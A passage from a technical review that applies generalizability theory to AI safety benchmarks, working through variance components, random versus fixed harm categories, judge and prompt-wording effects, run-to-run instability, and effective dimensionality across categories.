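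Some of that spread is noise. Even if all 20 models had the same universe score, their results would differ a little, because each model does badly on different items and in different categories. The expected values of the mean squares show how the components build up:

expected MS(pi:c) = var(pi:c)

expected MS(pc) = var(pi:c) + n_i var(pc)

expected MS(p) = var(pi:c) + n_i var(pc) + n_c n_i var(p)

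Each line adds one component to the line above it, so subtracting one mean square from the next and dividing by the new component's coefficient gives an estimate of that component.

Absolute error also requires var(c) and var(i:c), which come from two more mean squares, 21.32 for categories and 1.12 for items within categories. With 20 models, var(i:c) is (1.12 − 0.12)/20 = 0.05, and var(c) is (21.32 − 1.12 − 0.32 + 0.12)/(20 × 100) = 0.010. The residual, 0.12, is added back because subtracting 1.12 and 0.32 removes it twice. The table shows the remaining steps.

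| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| var(pi:c) | equal to its mean square | 0.12 |
| var(pc) | (0.32 − 0.12) / 100 | 0.002 |
| var(p) | (4.32 − 0.32) / 1,000 | 0.004 |
| Relative error variance | 0.002/10 + 0.12/1,000 = 0.0002 + 0.00012 | 0.00032 |
| Generalizability coefficient | 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.00032) | 0.926 |
| Absolute error variance | 0.010/10 + 0.05/1,000 + 0.00032 | 0.00137 |
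| Dependability coefficient | 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.00137) | 0.745 |

So about 93% of the variance in the models' overall scores would remain if the categories and items were replaced with other equally acceptable ones. The residual component is 60 times as large as the model-by-category component, but it contributes less to the relative error (0.00012 compared with 0.0002). This is because averaging divides the residual component by 1,000 and the model-by-category component by only 10.

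The dependability coefficient is much lower mainly because of var(c)/n_c, which is 0.001, or nearly three quarters of the absolute error variance. Another set of ten categories might be noticeably harder or easier for all the models. This hardly affects a choice between models, but it matters a lot for a claim that a model's unsafe rate is 25%.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) uses a more practical measure than the coefficient, the smallest difference between two models that would stand out from the noise at the 95% level. It is 1.96 × √(2 × relative error variance), which in this example is 0.050, or 5.0 percentage points. So even with a coefficient of 0.926, the benchmark could not separate models with unsafe rates of 21% and 25% at that level.

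Doubling the number of items within the same ten categories would halve only the residual term, raising the coefficient from 0.926 to 0.939. Even an unlimited number of items would raise it to no more than 0.004/0.0042, or 0.952. Classical test theory's Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the effect of lengthening a test, would be misleading here because it implies that doubling the items halves all the error, which would raise the coefficient to 0.962.

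### Random and fixed categories

The worked example treats the ten categories as random. The Council of Europe's *Generalizability Theory* defines random conditions as a sample from a much larger collection, and fixed conditions as the specific ones that interest the investigator. An evaluator treats categories as random to learn how the models would compare across all the kinds of harm that an equally acceptable taxonomy might have listed, and as fixed to learn only how they compare on these ten.

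With fixed categories, a model's particular weakness on fraud is part of what the evaluator wants to measure, because fraud will always be one of the ten. The term var(pc)/n_c therefore moves from the error to the variance of the universe scores, which becomes var(p) + var(pc)/n_c. The category component, var(c), also drops out of the absolute error, since nobody is imagining a different set of categories. Here are the results of both choices with exactly the same data:

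| | Random categories | Fixed categories |
|---|---|---|
| Universe-score variance | 0.0040 | 0.0042 |
| Relative error variance | 0.00032 | 0.00012 |
| Generalizability coefficient | 0.926 | 0.972 |
| Absolute error variance | 0.00137 | 0.00017 |
| Dependability coefficient | 0.745 | 0.961 |
| Smallest clear difference between two models | 5.0 points | 3.0 points |

With fixed categories, the 4-point gap is large enough to distinguish the two models. The evaluator can say that the model with the 21% unsafe rate is safer on these ten categories, but can't yet say that it is safer across the wider range of harms. A reader who sees only "reliability 0.97" may think it supports the broader claim. An analyst who pools the 1,000 items and ignores their categories also gets 0.972, and so has treated the categories as fixed, perhaps without meaning to.

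The two coefficients have a simple relationship, which Brennan takes from work by the measurement theorist Michael Kane. The coefficient for the wider universe is the coefficient for the fixed categories multiplied by a third number:

0.926 = 0.972 × 0.952

The 0.952 is var(p) / (var(p) + var(pc)/n_c). If evaluators could measure the ten categories without error, this ratio would be the squared correlation between models' averages over those ten and their averages over the whole universe of categories. Of the theory's quantities, this ratio is the closest to a measure of coverage. Kane describes generalizing within the fixed conditions as a matter of reliability, and generalizing beyond them as a matter of validity. Standardizing a test can improve reliability while reducing validity.

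Whether more categories increase coverage therefore depends on whether the categories are treated as random or fixed. If they are random, each new category is another draw from the universe, so var(pc)/n_c shrinks and the overall score better predicts results in untested categories. If they are fixed, the existing taxonomy is the whole universe and there is nothing left to cover. Adding a category then changes what the score measures, which may be desirable, but it doesn't make the score a better estimate of what it measured before.

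Treating categories as fixed suits a narrow claim, such as a company's statement that its product meets a standard with 12 named hazards. But benchmark authors who advertise a long list of categories as broad coverage invite readers to generalize beyond the list, so they should count the model-by-category interaction as error, which lowers their reliability figures.

Treating categories as random is a problem because nobody draws them at random. Brennan concedes that even test questions are seldom literally sampled at random, and calls the assumption a useful idealization. The assumption is fairly easy to defend for AILuminate's items, which were drawn randomly, but the benchmark's working group had no pool of hazards to draw from. A committee that deliberately picks very different harms may represent the universe better than a random draw would, in which case the formula overstates the error.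 If designers instead create categories by splitting old ones, the halves resemble each other more than two independent draws would, so dividing var(pc) by the new, larger n_c understates the error.

Evaluators can also keep the categories fixed without merging them into one score. In multivariate generalizability theory, each object of measurement has a separate universe score for every category, and analysts estimate how strongly these scores correlate. Yin applied this method to the bar examination, whose specifications fix the six areas of law. After correction for measurement error, the correlations between areas ranged from 0.80 to 0.99.

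However, evaluators can't treat every facet as fixed, because every repetition of the test would then use identical conditions and the error would be zero by definition. Brennan notes that no measurement procedure is that precise.

### Prompt wording and judges as further facets

The example has one verdict per response. If several judges score every response, the judge (j) becomes a facet crossed with models and items, and the relative error variance gains three terms, where n_j is the number of judges:

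var(pj)/n_j + var(pcj)/(n_c n_j) + var(pij:c)/(n_c n_i n_j)

The model-by-judge component, var(pj), is large if judges rank the models differently, for example because one judge favours a certain style of refusal. It isn't divided by n_c or n_i, so adding categories or items can't reduce it. Anand worked out that when a benchmark uses a single language model as its judge, the generalizability coefficient can't exceed var(p) / (var(p) + var(pj)), however many items the benchmark has. A judge that is equally strict with every model doesn't affect this limit and adds only to the absolute error.

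This problem can't be detected in a benchmark with only one judge, because the model-by-judge interaction is counted as part of var(p). Suppose that 0.0005 of the example's var(p) of 0.004 comes from the judge's tendency to favor or penalize particular models. The variance of the overall scores is still 0.00432, but only 0.0035 of it would persist with other judges, so the coefficient is 0.81 instead of 0.926.

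Prompt wording can vary in either the request to the model or the instructions to the judge. SORRY-Bench applies the same transformations to all its base prompts, so the wording of its requests is a facet crossed with items. If each request instead had its own free paraphrases, the paraphrases would be nested in items. In both designs, if a category's 100 prompts were 25 requests in four wordings each, averaging over all 100 would reduce the error from the choice of requests only as much as averaging over 25 requests would.

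A simulated example in Kishore (2026), *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, shows how easily evaluators can overlook these facets. Three language models serve as raters, and the objects of measurement are 120 written requests by learners of English. Each model rates every request using four wordings of the same instructions, with five runs per wording. Repeated runs with one model and one wording agree closely, at about 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the generalizability coefficient for a single rating is 0.74 when other models and wordings are considered equally acceptable. Five runs raise the coefficient to 0.78, while four ratings from two models with two wordings each raise it to 0.88.

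Judges can be treated as random or fixed, just as categories can. Kishore's coefficient for all four wordings and three models, with one run each, is 0.93 if the models stand for any capable rater (random) and 0.98 if they are the only raters of interest (fixed). *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats items and the wording of instructions as random but judges as fixed, because researchers usually choose their judges deliberately. Anand treats judges as a sample and notes that the results depend on which judges the evaluator would admit to the universe.

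### Limits of the method

Benchmark studies often include few models, which makes var(p) hard to estimate. If the scores in the example are roughly normally distributed, a 95% interval for var(p) runs from about 0.002 to 0.009 with 20 models, and from about 0.001 to 0.035 with five. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), whose main analysis had five models, gives intervals for the generalizability coefficient in three supplementary analyses. All three intervals start at 0 and end between 0.75 and 0.89. Anand tested 42 systems, and the interval for var(p) was still wider than the estimate. The smallest clear difference doesn't involve var(p), so its interval was only about 7% either way, and Anand therefore uses that measure as the main result.

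The coefficient also depends on which models are tested. If the evaluator in the example dropped the best and worst models and var(p) fell to 0.001, the coefficient would fall to 0.76, even though the benchmark and the errors were unchanged. Adding a few very unsafe models would raise the coefficient without making the benchmark better at separating the leading ones.

Variance estimates are also imprecise when there are few judges or categories. In Kishore's example, the variance component for the severity of the three rating models is 0.077, with an interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The simple formulas also require categories of equal size, which AILuminate has but AIR-Bench and SafetyFlowBench do not. Mixed-effects models can handle unequal sizes and missing scores, but they can't compensate for having too few AI models or judges.

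When responses are scored only as safe or unsafe, a model that responds unsafely to a prompt half the time will get either 0 or 1 on a single run. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* explains that one run per item can't distinguish this chance variation from a lasting weakness on that prompt. Repeated runs can, provided each one produces a fresh result. In Anand's study, 99.8% of the repeated judgments were initially copies that an intermediary service had stored, which would have made the judges appear perfectly consistent.

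The variance of a binary score also depends on its average. The five components in the example add up to 0.186, which corresponds to an average unsafe rate of about 25%, since 0.25 × 0.75 is 0.1875. At an average of 1%, they could add up to no more than about 0.01. Components from a group of models with high unsafe rates therefore don't apply to a group with low ones. Even within one group, a single figure for the error will be too large for models that almost never fail and too small for those that fail about half the time.

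Estimates of a variance component can also be negative, although a variance can't be. If the model-by-category mean square in the example had been 0.10 instead of 0.32, the estimate of var(pc) would be (0.10 − 0.12)/100 = −0.0002. This happens by chance when the true component is close to zero or the study is small. Analysts usually replace the negative value with 0, as the program in AIMS Foundations' *Source code for torch_measure.metrics.generalizability* (2026) does. A reported 0 may therefore mean only that the study was too small to detect a modest interaction, not that the models rank the same way in every category.

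None of these calculations can detect missing content. Messing gives the example of a toxicity benchmark without any coded hate speech, which would produce precise but incomplete estimates. Treating categories as random doesn't solve this, because it only supports conclusions about categories similar to those in the sample. The calculations also can't detect errors that all the conditions share. Kishore built a preference for longer texts into all the simulated raters, and this bias increased the variance that the analysis counts as genuine differences between texts.

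## Variation measured in actual benchmarks: items, prompts, judges and categories

Several studies from 2026 estimate these components of variation from real test results. The studies address different questions, so a component that dominates in one can be tiny in another. *Safety Under Scaffolding*, by David Gringras of Harvard University, is the most relevant to adding categories because it estimates how much model rankings change from one kind of safety test to another.

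### How far rankings change between safety tests

Gringras tested six models on four benchmarks. BBQ tests for social bias, TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions, and a set of opinion questions tests for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The fourth combines XSTest with part of OR-Bench and checks whether a model refuses harmful requests but answers harmless ones that sound harmful.

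Each model answered the items directly and through three scaffolds, programs that call a model one or more times to complete a task. One scaffold gave the model simple tools such as a calculator. Another had a second copy of the model criticise the first answer. The third, map-reduce, split each question into parts and combined the answers. The analysis covers 60,112 responses, each scored as safe or unsafe:

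| Source | Share of the variation between single responses |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 15.1% |
| Model-by-benchmark interaction | 1.9% |
| Model | 1.5% |
| Scaffold-by-benchmark interaction | 1.5% |
| Model-by-scaffold interaction | 0.5% |
| Scaffold | 0.5% |
| Residual | 77.6% |

Each benchmark here is equivalent to a category within a larger benchmark. The 15.1% for benchmarks reflects how hard each test is for all the models, which doesn't affect their ranking. When the models answered directly, 83.5% of their TruthfulQA responses counted as safe, but only 33.8% of their responses to the sycophancy questions did. The residual is large because it includes differences between items, which mostly average out over hundreds of items. For a ranking, the relevant figures are the 1.5% for models and the 1.9% for their interaction with benchmarks. The interaction is the larger of the two, so which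 model looks safer depends heavily on the test used.

Gringras also calculated a generalizability coefficient for the models' average scores, treating both benchmarks and scaffolds as random. This analysis covers only five models because Gemini 3 Pro had no valid results on the sycophancy benchmark, where an older version of Gemini had produced the responses attributed to it. The coefficient is 0.251, so only about a quarter of the variance in the five averages would be expected to persist with other benchmarks and scaffolds. The model-by-benchmark interaction makes up 58.8% of the random variance.

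A D-study then projected a coefficient of 0.51 for 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds. Nearly all of that gain comes from the added benchmarks. If all the error came from the model-by-benchmark interaction, tripling the number of benchmarks would by itself raise the coefficient to 0.50. On the same assumption, reaching 0.8 would take about 48 benchmarks.

Adding more items would hardly reduce the error. The benchmarks already have between 500 and 817 items each, and by a rough calculation, noise from individual items accounts for at most about 3% of the error. The models' rankings changed from one kind of test to another, and only adding more kinds of test can average out that variation. These results are therefore the best available evidence for adding categories.

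But the four benchmarks differ more than the categories of a typical safety benchmark do. In the XSTest and OR-Bench set, 375 of the 500 items are harmless requests that the model should answer, so a model that refuses too readily loses points. AILuminate's 12 hazards all test whether a model avoids giving an unacceptable response. Model rankings probably change less between AILuminate's hazards than between tests that reward opposite behavior.

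The coefficient also depends on which benchmarks are included. It rises from 0.25 to 0.58 without the sycophancy questions, so the composite of three benchmarks looks more reliable than the composite of four. Adding a category can lower the estimated reliability if the models rank quite differently in it, a drop that D-study formulas never predict.

Five models are too few to settle any of this. The 95% interval for the coefficient runs from 0.000 to 0.879, from useless to very good. Much of that width is due to one model. Claude Opus 4.6 has an overall safe rate of 80.5%, and the other four are between 66.8% and 70.5%, so the estimated variance between models comes largely from Opus. The interval comes from repeatedly drawing five models at random from the five, with replacement. About a third of these draws leave Opus out, and the other models differ so little that the estimate of var(p)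 will often be zero in those draws.

Other reasonable analyses also change the estimate substantially. It is 0.37 when Gemini is restored using a method that tolerates missing data, and 0.00 with the data before exclusions. Gringras concludes that a single composite score is not a defensible basis for deciding whether to deploy a model. The data support that conclusion, but they don't show that the composite is unreliable, or that 12 benchmarks would give 0.51 with another group of models.

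### Judges and wording

Messing, whose salary for the work came from MLCommons, estimated the sources of error in AILuminate itself. The study used 36 demonstration prompts and responses from four models, which left 141 responses after three exclusions. Three language models judged the responses, using five wordings of the judging instructions and eight repetitions. The table shows how much each source contributes to the error in the average safety rating:

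| Source | Share of the error in the average |
|---|---|
| Judge panel | 43.8% |
| Differences between items in the same hazard category | 20.8% |
| Item-by-judge interaction | 16.7% |
| Interaction of judge and instruction wording | 12.4% |
| Instruction wording alone | under 0.5% |

Each remaining component is below 5%. An "item" in this study is a prompt and one model's response to it. The three sources that involve judges add up to 73%, or 68% to 83% when any one judge is left out.

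The study provides little evidence about hazard categories. Its 36 prompts cover 12 hazards, an average of three prompts and about 12 responses per hazard. Of the judgments, 94% were safe, which corresponds to eight or nine unsafe responses out of 141, or fewer than one per hazard. That is too few to show whether the hazards differ in difficulty, let alone whether models rank differently from one hazard to the next.

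The percentages also depend on the size of the test, because they describe the error that remains after averaging. AILuminate's official set has 12,000 prompts, 85 times as many as the 141 responses here. With that many responses, the two components that involve items would shrink to about a hundredth of their size. The components from the judge panel and its interaction with the wording would not shrink, so they would make up nearly all the error. Adding a thirteenth hazard or another thousand prompts would not reduce them.

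Using more judges would reduce the standard error. Messing projects that judging the same 141 responses with three judges and three wordings, instead of one of each, would cut it by 49% but require nine times as many judgments. Using all five wordings, all three judges and eight repetitions would require 120 times the original number of judgments and cut the standard error by only another 5%.

All of this concerns the error in an average, not in a ranking. When the same judge has scored two models, the important component for choosing between them is the model-by-judge interaction, which Messing acknowledges the study doesn't measure. So we can't conclude that judges account for 44% of the uncertainty about which model is safer.

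Since version 1.2, AILuminate has used a single judge, an evaluator that MLCommons trained. The share of the variation in scores that comes from the choice of judge counts as error only for people who would also accept scores from other judges.

Messing applied the same method to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and found almost the reverse. MMLU has an answer key, so it needs no judge. Differences between questions in the same category account for 72.2% of the error in the average, and differences between categories for 7.7%. The interaction between questions and models adds 10.5%, and the wording of the prompt 2.7%. Adding questions therefore makes the average more precise, and it matters much less whether they come from new subjects. MMLU measures capability, so these proportions may not carry over to safety tests.

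The small figure for wording depends on which wordings count as equivalent. It comes from four versions of the prompt, and accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across them. Messing excluded a fifth version, which didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, because many responses ran long and were cut off before they reached an answer. Counting those responses as wrong would have raised the share for wording to 70%.

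The effect of judging also varies by category. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) used the same judge throughout for HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, and changed only the wording of the judge's instructions. Results for copyright moved by 39.6 percentage points, while results for harassment didn't move at all. Several pairs of models in the middle of the ranking changed places, so wording can affect comparisons between models as well as averages. New categories like copyright, where people disagree about what counts as harm, could have more judging error than the existing ones.

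Gringras found a similar contrast between whole benchmarks. GPT-5.2 rescored about 200 responses, and its agreement with the original scoring on the multiple-choice tests BBQ and TruthfulQA was 0.93 and 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was only 0.49 on the XSTest and OR-Bench set, the one that needs a judge to decide whether a response is a refusal.

Benchmarks also usually hold the test format constant. In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models the same questions with and without multiple-choice options. Removing the options raised the share of safe responses from 94.3% to 99.2% on BBQ items and from 33.7% to 53.3% on sycophancy items. It also changed the models' ranking on sycophancy, where GPT-5.2 did best with options and Opus 4.6 did best without them. A judge scored only the open-ended answers, so the gap could come partly from the scoring and doesn't show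 that the models behaved less safely in one format. But a benchmark with only multiple-choice items would have this effect in every category it added.

### Repeated responses to the same prompt

A model can refuse a request once and comply with it the next time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench to four fairly small open models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures (a setting that controls how random the output is). A judge labelled each response as refusing, partly complying or complying. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of prompts received more than one label.

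For one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also compared single responses with the majority label over repeated runs:

| Temperature | Agreement of one response with the majority | Agreement of the majority of three |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 95.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.7 | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| 1.0 | 90.3% | 94.8% |
| All temperatures together | 92.5% | 95.1% |

The majority label comes from the same small set of responses, so it isn't an independent standard of truth. Some of the instability comes from the judge. When Larsen kept only the responses that two judges had labelled the same way, the share of prompts with changing labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. For 154 prompts, all five responses were exactly identical, but the judge gave them mixed labels for 9 of those prompts.

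A single run has a 7.5% chance of mislabelling a prompt, but most of these errors cancel in an average over many prompts. On average, 94.4% of Llama's responses to a prompt had the same label, so random differences between runs add a standard error of at most 0.8 percentage points to the refusal rate over all 876 prompts. For a category of 18 prompts, the average in AIR-Bench's narrowest level, it could be as high as 5.6 points. Running each prompt only once is therefore a much bigger problem for the scores of small categories than for composite scores.

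Instability also varies by category. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses agreed. By this measure, 89% of the 112 copyright prompts were unstable, compared with 22% of the hacking prompts and none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Copyright was also the category most sensitive to the judge's instructions in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*. However, the two studies share a source of prompts, so they aren't independent evidence.

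Broadwater (2026) argues more directly for depth over breadth in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*. The study tested four models on five prompts from each of AIR-Bench's 45 third-level categories. The shallow test ran each prompt three times at temperature 0. The deep test ran each prompt 100 times at temperature 0, 50 times at 0.5 and 20 times at 0.8. Models with similar shallow-test scores had deep-test failure rates that differed by up to a factor of two, and for most prompts the estimates took 20 to 50 runs to stabilize.

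Broadwater's conclusion that shallow testing systematically underestimates risk goes further than the evidence. If runs are independent, repetition makes the figure for each prompt more precise, but the expected share of failures is the same after three runs as after 100. Some of the gap between the two tests may also arise because the shallow scores are calculated per prompt and the deep ones per response. The shallow test had already found one model failing in about 32% of its responses and the other three in 7% to 11%.

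Repeating a prompt is still the only way to learn that a model fails on it one time in twenty, which matters to a company whose users will send similar requests thousands of times. Repetition can also reveal patterns that single responses obscure. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 model configurations on harmful prompts in 18 categories and ten languages. With one response per prompt, the strongest common pattern in the results accounted for only 24% of the variance, because random variation between responses obscured the rest. Such noise can make categories look more independent than they are.

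### What capability benchmarks add

Studies of capability benchmarks benefit greatly from the number of models they can include. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks that test skills such as advanced mathematics and instruction following. Each observation is one model's score on one benchmark. The researchers grouped the models by architecture, by contributor (the account that submitted the model) and by deployment type, such as whether developers had tuned the model for chat.

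The benchmark accounts for 43.1% of the variance, the contributor for 8.6%, the architecture for 4.2% and the deployment type for 1.9%. The error in a ranking consists of the interactions that involve the benchmark, which add up to about 15% of the variance, and the residual, which is another 15%.

The components that don't involve the benchmark, which represent lasting differences between models, total 27%. Dividing the 30% of error by six benchmarks gives a generalizability coefficient of about 0.85. With four benchmarks, the coefficient would be about 0.78. As a rough comparison, Gringras's safety study also used four benchmarks, and its coefficient was 0.25. Adding benchmarks to this leaderboard would therefore improve the overall ranking only slightly.

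That doesn't mean capability tests are inherently more consistent than safety tests. The leaderboard includes everything from very small models to large ones, and Hardy and colleagues attribute about 40% of all the variation to size. Models that differ so much are easy to rank, whereas Gringras compared a handful of leading models, most of which had similar averages. Even on the leaderboard, the order at the top changes easily. When Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the models by an estimate of general ability that allows for noise, about 90% of the top tenth stayed there, but only one model in the top 1% did.

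The shares are also uncertain because there are only six benchmarks, despite the thousands of models. A second estimate of the benchmark's share, using a different statistical method, has a 95% interval from 25% to 79%.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published guidance on the related problem of generalizing from a benchmark's questions to similar ones. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions it might have contained. Benchmark accuracy treats items as fixed, whereas generalized accuracy treats them as random. The paper illustrates the distinction with 22 leading models and three capability benchmarks.

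According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of this work, the margin of error is larger for generalized accuracy, and two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Evaluators often report a score without saying which accuracy they mean. The usual formula for the standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, is valid for generalized accuracy but overstates the uncertainty in benchmark accuracy.

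Keller and colleagues also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. The models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests, but the variation behind those averages differed. On word problems about simple tables, the models answered each question fairly consistently, but some questions were much harder than others. On a task about whether arguments are logically valid, the questions were more alike in difficulty, and the models' answers to each one varied more. Adding questions would therefore help make the first score more precise, while repeated runs would do more for the second.

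With a safety benchmark, a buyer could use generalized accuracy to estimate how a model would do on fraud prompts nobody has written yet, but not on kinds of harm the benchmark leaves out.

### Which of these components more categories would reduce

The table lists the studies that separate the components of variation. Their percentages aren't comparable, because some describe single responses and others describe the error left after averaging.

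| Study | Object of measurement | Facets | Largest component |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety Under Scaffolding*, all responses | Single responses of six models | Benchmark, scaffold | Residual, including differences between items (77.6%) |
| *Safety Under Scaffolding*, averages | Five models | Benchmark, scaffold | Model-by-benchmark interaction (58.8%) |
| Messing, AILuminate | Average safety rating of 141 responses | Item, judge, instruction wording, temperature, run | Judge panel (43.8%) |
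| Messing, MMLU | Average accuracy of three models | Question, category, prompt wording, temperature, run | Questions within categories (72.2%) |
| Hardy and colleagues | More than 4,000 models, grouped by origin and type | Benchmark | Benchmark (43.1%) |

Adding categories would reduce the effect of the model-by-category interaction, the main obstacle to ranking Gringras's five models, but only to the extent that models rank differently in the new categories for reasons unrelated to the old ones. It would also average out differences in difficulty between categories, the largest component of variation on the leaderboard. This would make the level of a score more precise but not the ranking.

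Variation between items, and between runs of the same item, would shrink if the new categories brought additional prompts. The reduction would come from the extra prompts rather than the category labels, since adding the same number of prompts to the old categories would reduce this variation just as much.

The judge's share would remain, and so would the effects of test format and of wording shared by every category. In a benchmark as large as AILuminate, these are probably the main sources of error in the average unsafe rate, and the way to reduce them is to vary the judges, formats and wordings.

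None of these studies estimates the model-by-category interaction within a single safety benchmark, the component that would matter most to a designer considering a new category. Gringras's four tests are too different from one another to stand in for hazard categories, and Messing had only about three prompts per hazard. AILuminate's official results, with 1,000 prompts per hazard, would be enough for such an estimate. Until somebody publishes one, the best evidence is how strongly models' scores correlate across categories.

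## How many independent differences between models the categories reveal

Researchers estimate a benchmark's empirical breadth (the number of independent ways models differ on it) from the correlations between category scores. They use methods that psychologists developed to find out how many abilities a set of tests measures.

### From correlations to a single number

The analysis starts with a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each category. The correlation between two columns is 1 if their scores plot as a rising straight line, −1 if they plot as a falling one, and 0 if they have no linear relationship. A benchmark with 12 categories has 66 pairs of columns, and one with 314 has 49,141, so analysts need a way to summarize the correlations.

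Factor analysis tries to reproduce all the correlations from a few unobserved variables, called factors. If a general tendency to refuse explained every correlation, one factor would be enough. Principal component analysis, a simpler related method, finds the weighted combination of columns on which the models differ most, then the combination that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. These combinations are called components, and the amount of variation along each one is its eigenvalue. If every column has the same variance, the eigenvalues can be scaled to add up to the number of categories.

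Effective dimensionality (ED) condenses the eigenvalues, written λ, into one number:

ED = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λₙ²)

With three uncorrelated categories, the eigenvalues are 1, 1 and 1, so ED is 3²/3 = 3. If every pair of categories has a correlation of 0.9, the largest eigenvalue is 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 2.8 and the other two are 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. The eigenvalues still add up to 3, but their squares add up to 7.84 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 7.86. ED is therefore 9/7.86, or about 1.15, which means the three categories reveal little more than one would.

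When every pair of n categories has the same correlation r, the formula simplifies to n / (1 + (n − 1)r²). The table shows its values for longer lists of categories.

| Correlation between every pair | ED of 3 categories | ED of 12 categories | ED of 314 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 12 | 314 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.15 | 1.21 | 1.23 |

As the number of categories grows, the effective dimensionality (ED) approaches 1/r², where r is the correlation between each pair of categories. With correlations of 0.5, ED can't exceed 4, so going from 12 categories to 314 adds less than one effective dimension. A designer who wants more breadth needs categories that correlate weakly with the existing ones.

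Noise makes ED too high. Suppose three categories measure exactly the same tendency, but each has so few prompts that half the variance in its scores is random. The observed correlations will be 0.5 and ED will be 2, although the models differ in only one way. To see which components could be noise, analysts use a form of parallel analysis. They shuffle the scores within each column, which destroys any relationship between columns, and keep only the original components that are larger than nearly all of those from the shuffled data.

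ED can also be too low, because it gives little weight to small differences. Eigenvalues of 10, 1 and 1 give an ED of 144/102, about 1.4, even if all three components are real. A low ED therefore means that one difference dominates, but others may still matter.

### Category labels in capability benchmarks

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, calculated ED for 22 capability benchmarks and found that category labels were a poor guide to it. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models can use software functions correctly, has 20 categories. Sha and Zhao grouped these by how strongly the scores of 109 models correlated, and got seven groups. For example, simple function calls in Python, Java and JavaScript fell into one group, with correlations of up to 0.84.

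The ED calculated from the benchmark's individual items was only 1.5, with one component accounting for 81% of the variance. The grouping shows how many sets of categories are distinguishable, while ED also reflects how much the models differ along each component. The models may have seven recognisable skills, but most of the variation between them is in overall ability.

BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 practical programming tasks, has a single label and an ED of 29. Much of this figure is probably noise, since random results in a table of the same size would have an ED of about 135. Only eight components were larger than those from shuffled data. When Sha and Zhao randomly split the 153 models into halves, only the largest component clearly reappeared in both, and the second largest reappeared marginally. They conclude that two or three components are reproducible. The comparison between the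 benchmarks is more reliable than the individual figures. With 300 tasks and 50 models from each, BigCodeBench still had an ED of 19.7 and the function-calling benchmark had 1.5.

Sha and Zhao also tested whether a variety of topics increases breadth, and found that it made little difference. The ED was about 18 for 100 BigCodeBench tasks that all use pandas, a software library for working with tables of data, and about 19 for 100 tasks spread over seven libraries. The patterns of success mattered much more. Choosing the 100 tasks on which models passed and failed in the most similar patterns reduced the ED to about 10.

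It is less clear why some tasks behaved differently from others. Library overlap, difficulty and solution length together explained 10.6% of the variation in how strongly tasks correlated. Sha and Zhao attribute the rest to the tasks' logical structure, but they did not measure that structure, and some of the remaining variation must be due to chance.

Results for safety categories might differ from those for software libraries. A developer can train a model to refuse questions about weapons while doing little about harassment, whereas few developers would deliberately neglect one programming library. Safety data is needed to determine whether models differ by type of harm.

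### What separates models on safety benchmarks

In the broadest safety analysis, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used item response theory to estimate the ability of 134 models separately on each of eight benchmarks. This method accounts for how difficult each item is and how sharply it separates models. One factor explained 47% of the variance in the estimates, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The three factors are strictness of refusal, truthfulness and contextual harm.

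HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, OR-Bench-Hard and a benchmark of stylistically disguised requests all reflect how strictly models refuse. OR-Bench-Hard tests whether models answer harmless requests that look harmful, so stricter models tend to do worse on it. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench have a correlation of 0.89, and both correlate negatively with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, at between −0.67 and −0.77. Strictness of refusal is almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) and moderately correlated with contextual harm (0.65).

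Two of the statistical criteria support three factors and two others support two, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues firmly conclude only that there are "at least two".

The names of the factors call for even more caution. AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer both consist of harmful requests, yet AdvBench belongs to the contextual-harm factor and Do-Not-Answer to the truthfulness factor. The factors match the benchmarks' scoring methods better than their subjects. Language models judge the responses in all four benchmarks in the refusal factor. Only the two benchmarks in the contextual-harm factor, AdvBench and a health benchmark, rely on matching fixed phrases. The remaining two use a trained classifier and a measure of text similarity. Some of the apparent differences between kinds of safety may therefore come from differences in scoring.

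*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) combined the prompts from five safety benchmarks with the scoring methods from all five and applied every combination to 13 open models. The choice of scoring method introduced more variation than the choice of prompts. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. With so few models, this result is only exploratory, but it suggests that two categories called "privacy" may measure different things. Category names alone therefore don't show whether a category adds coverage or repeats an existing one.

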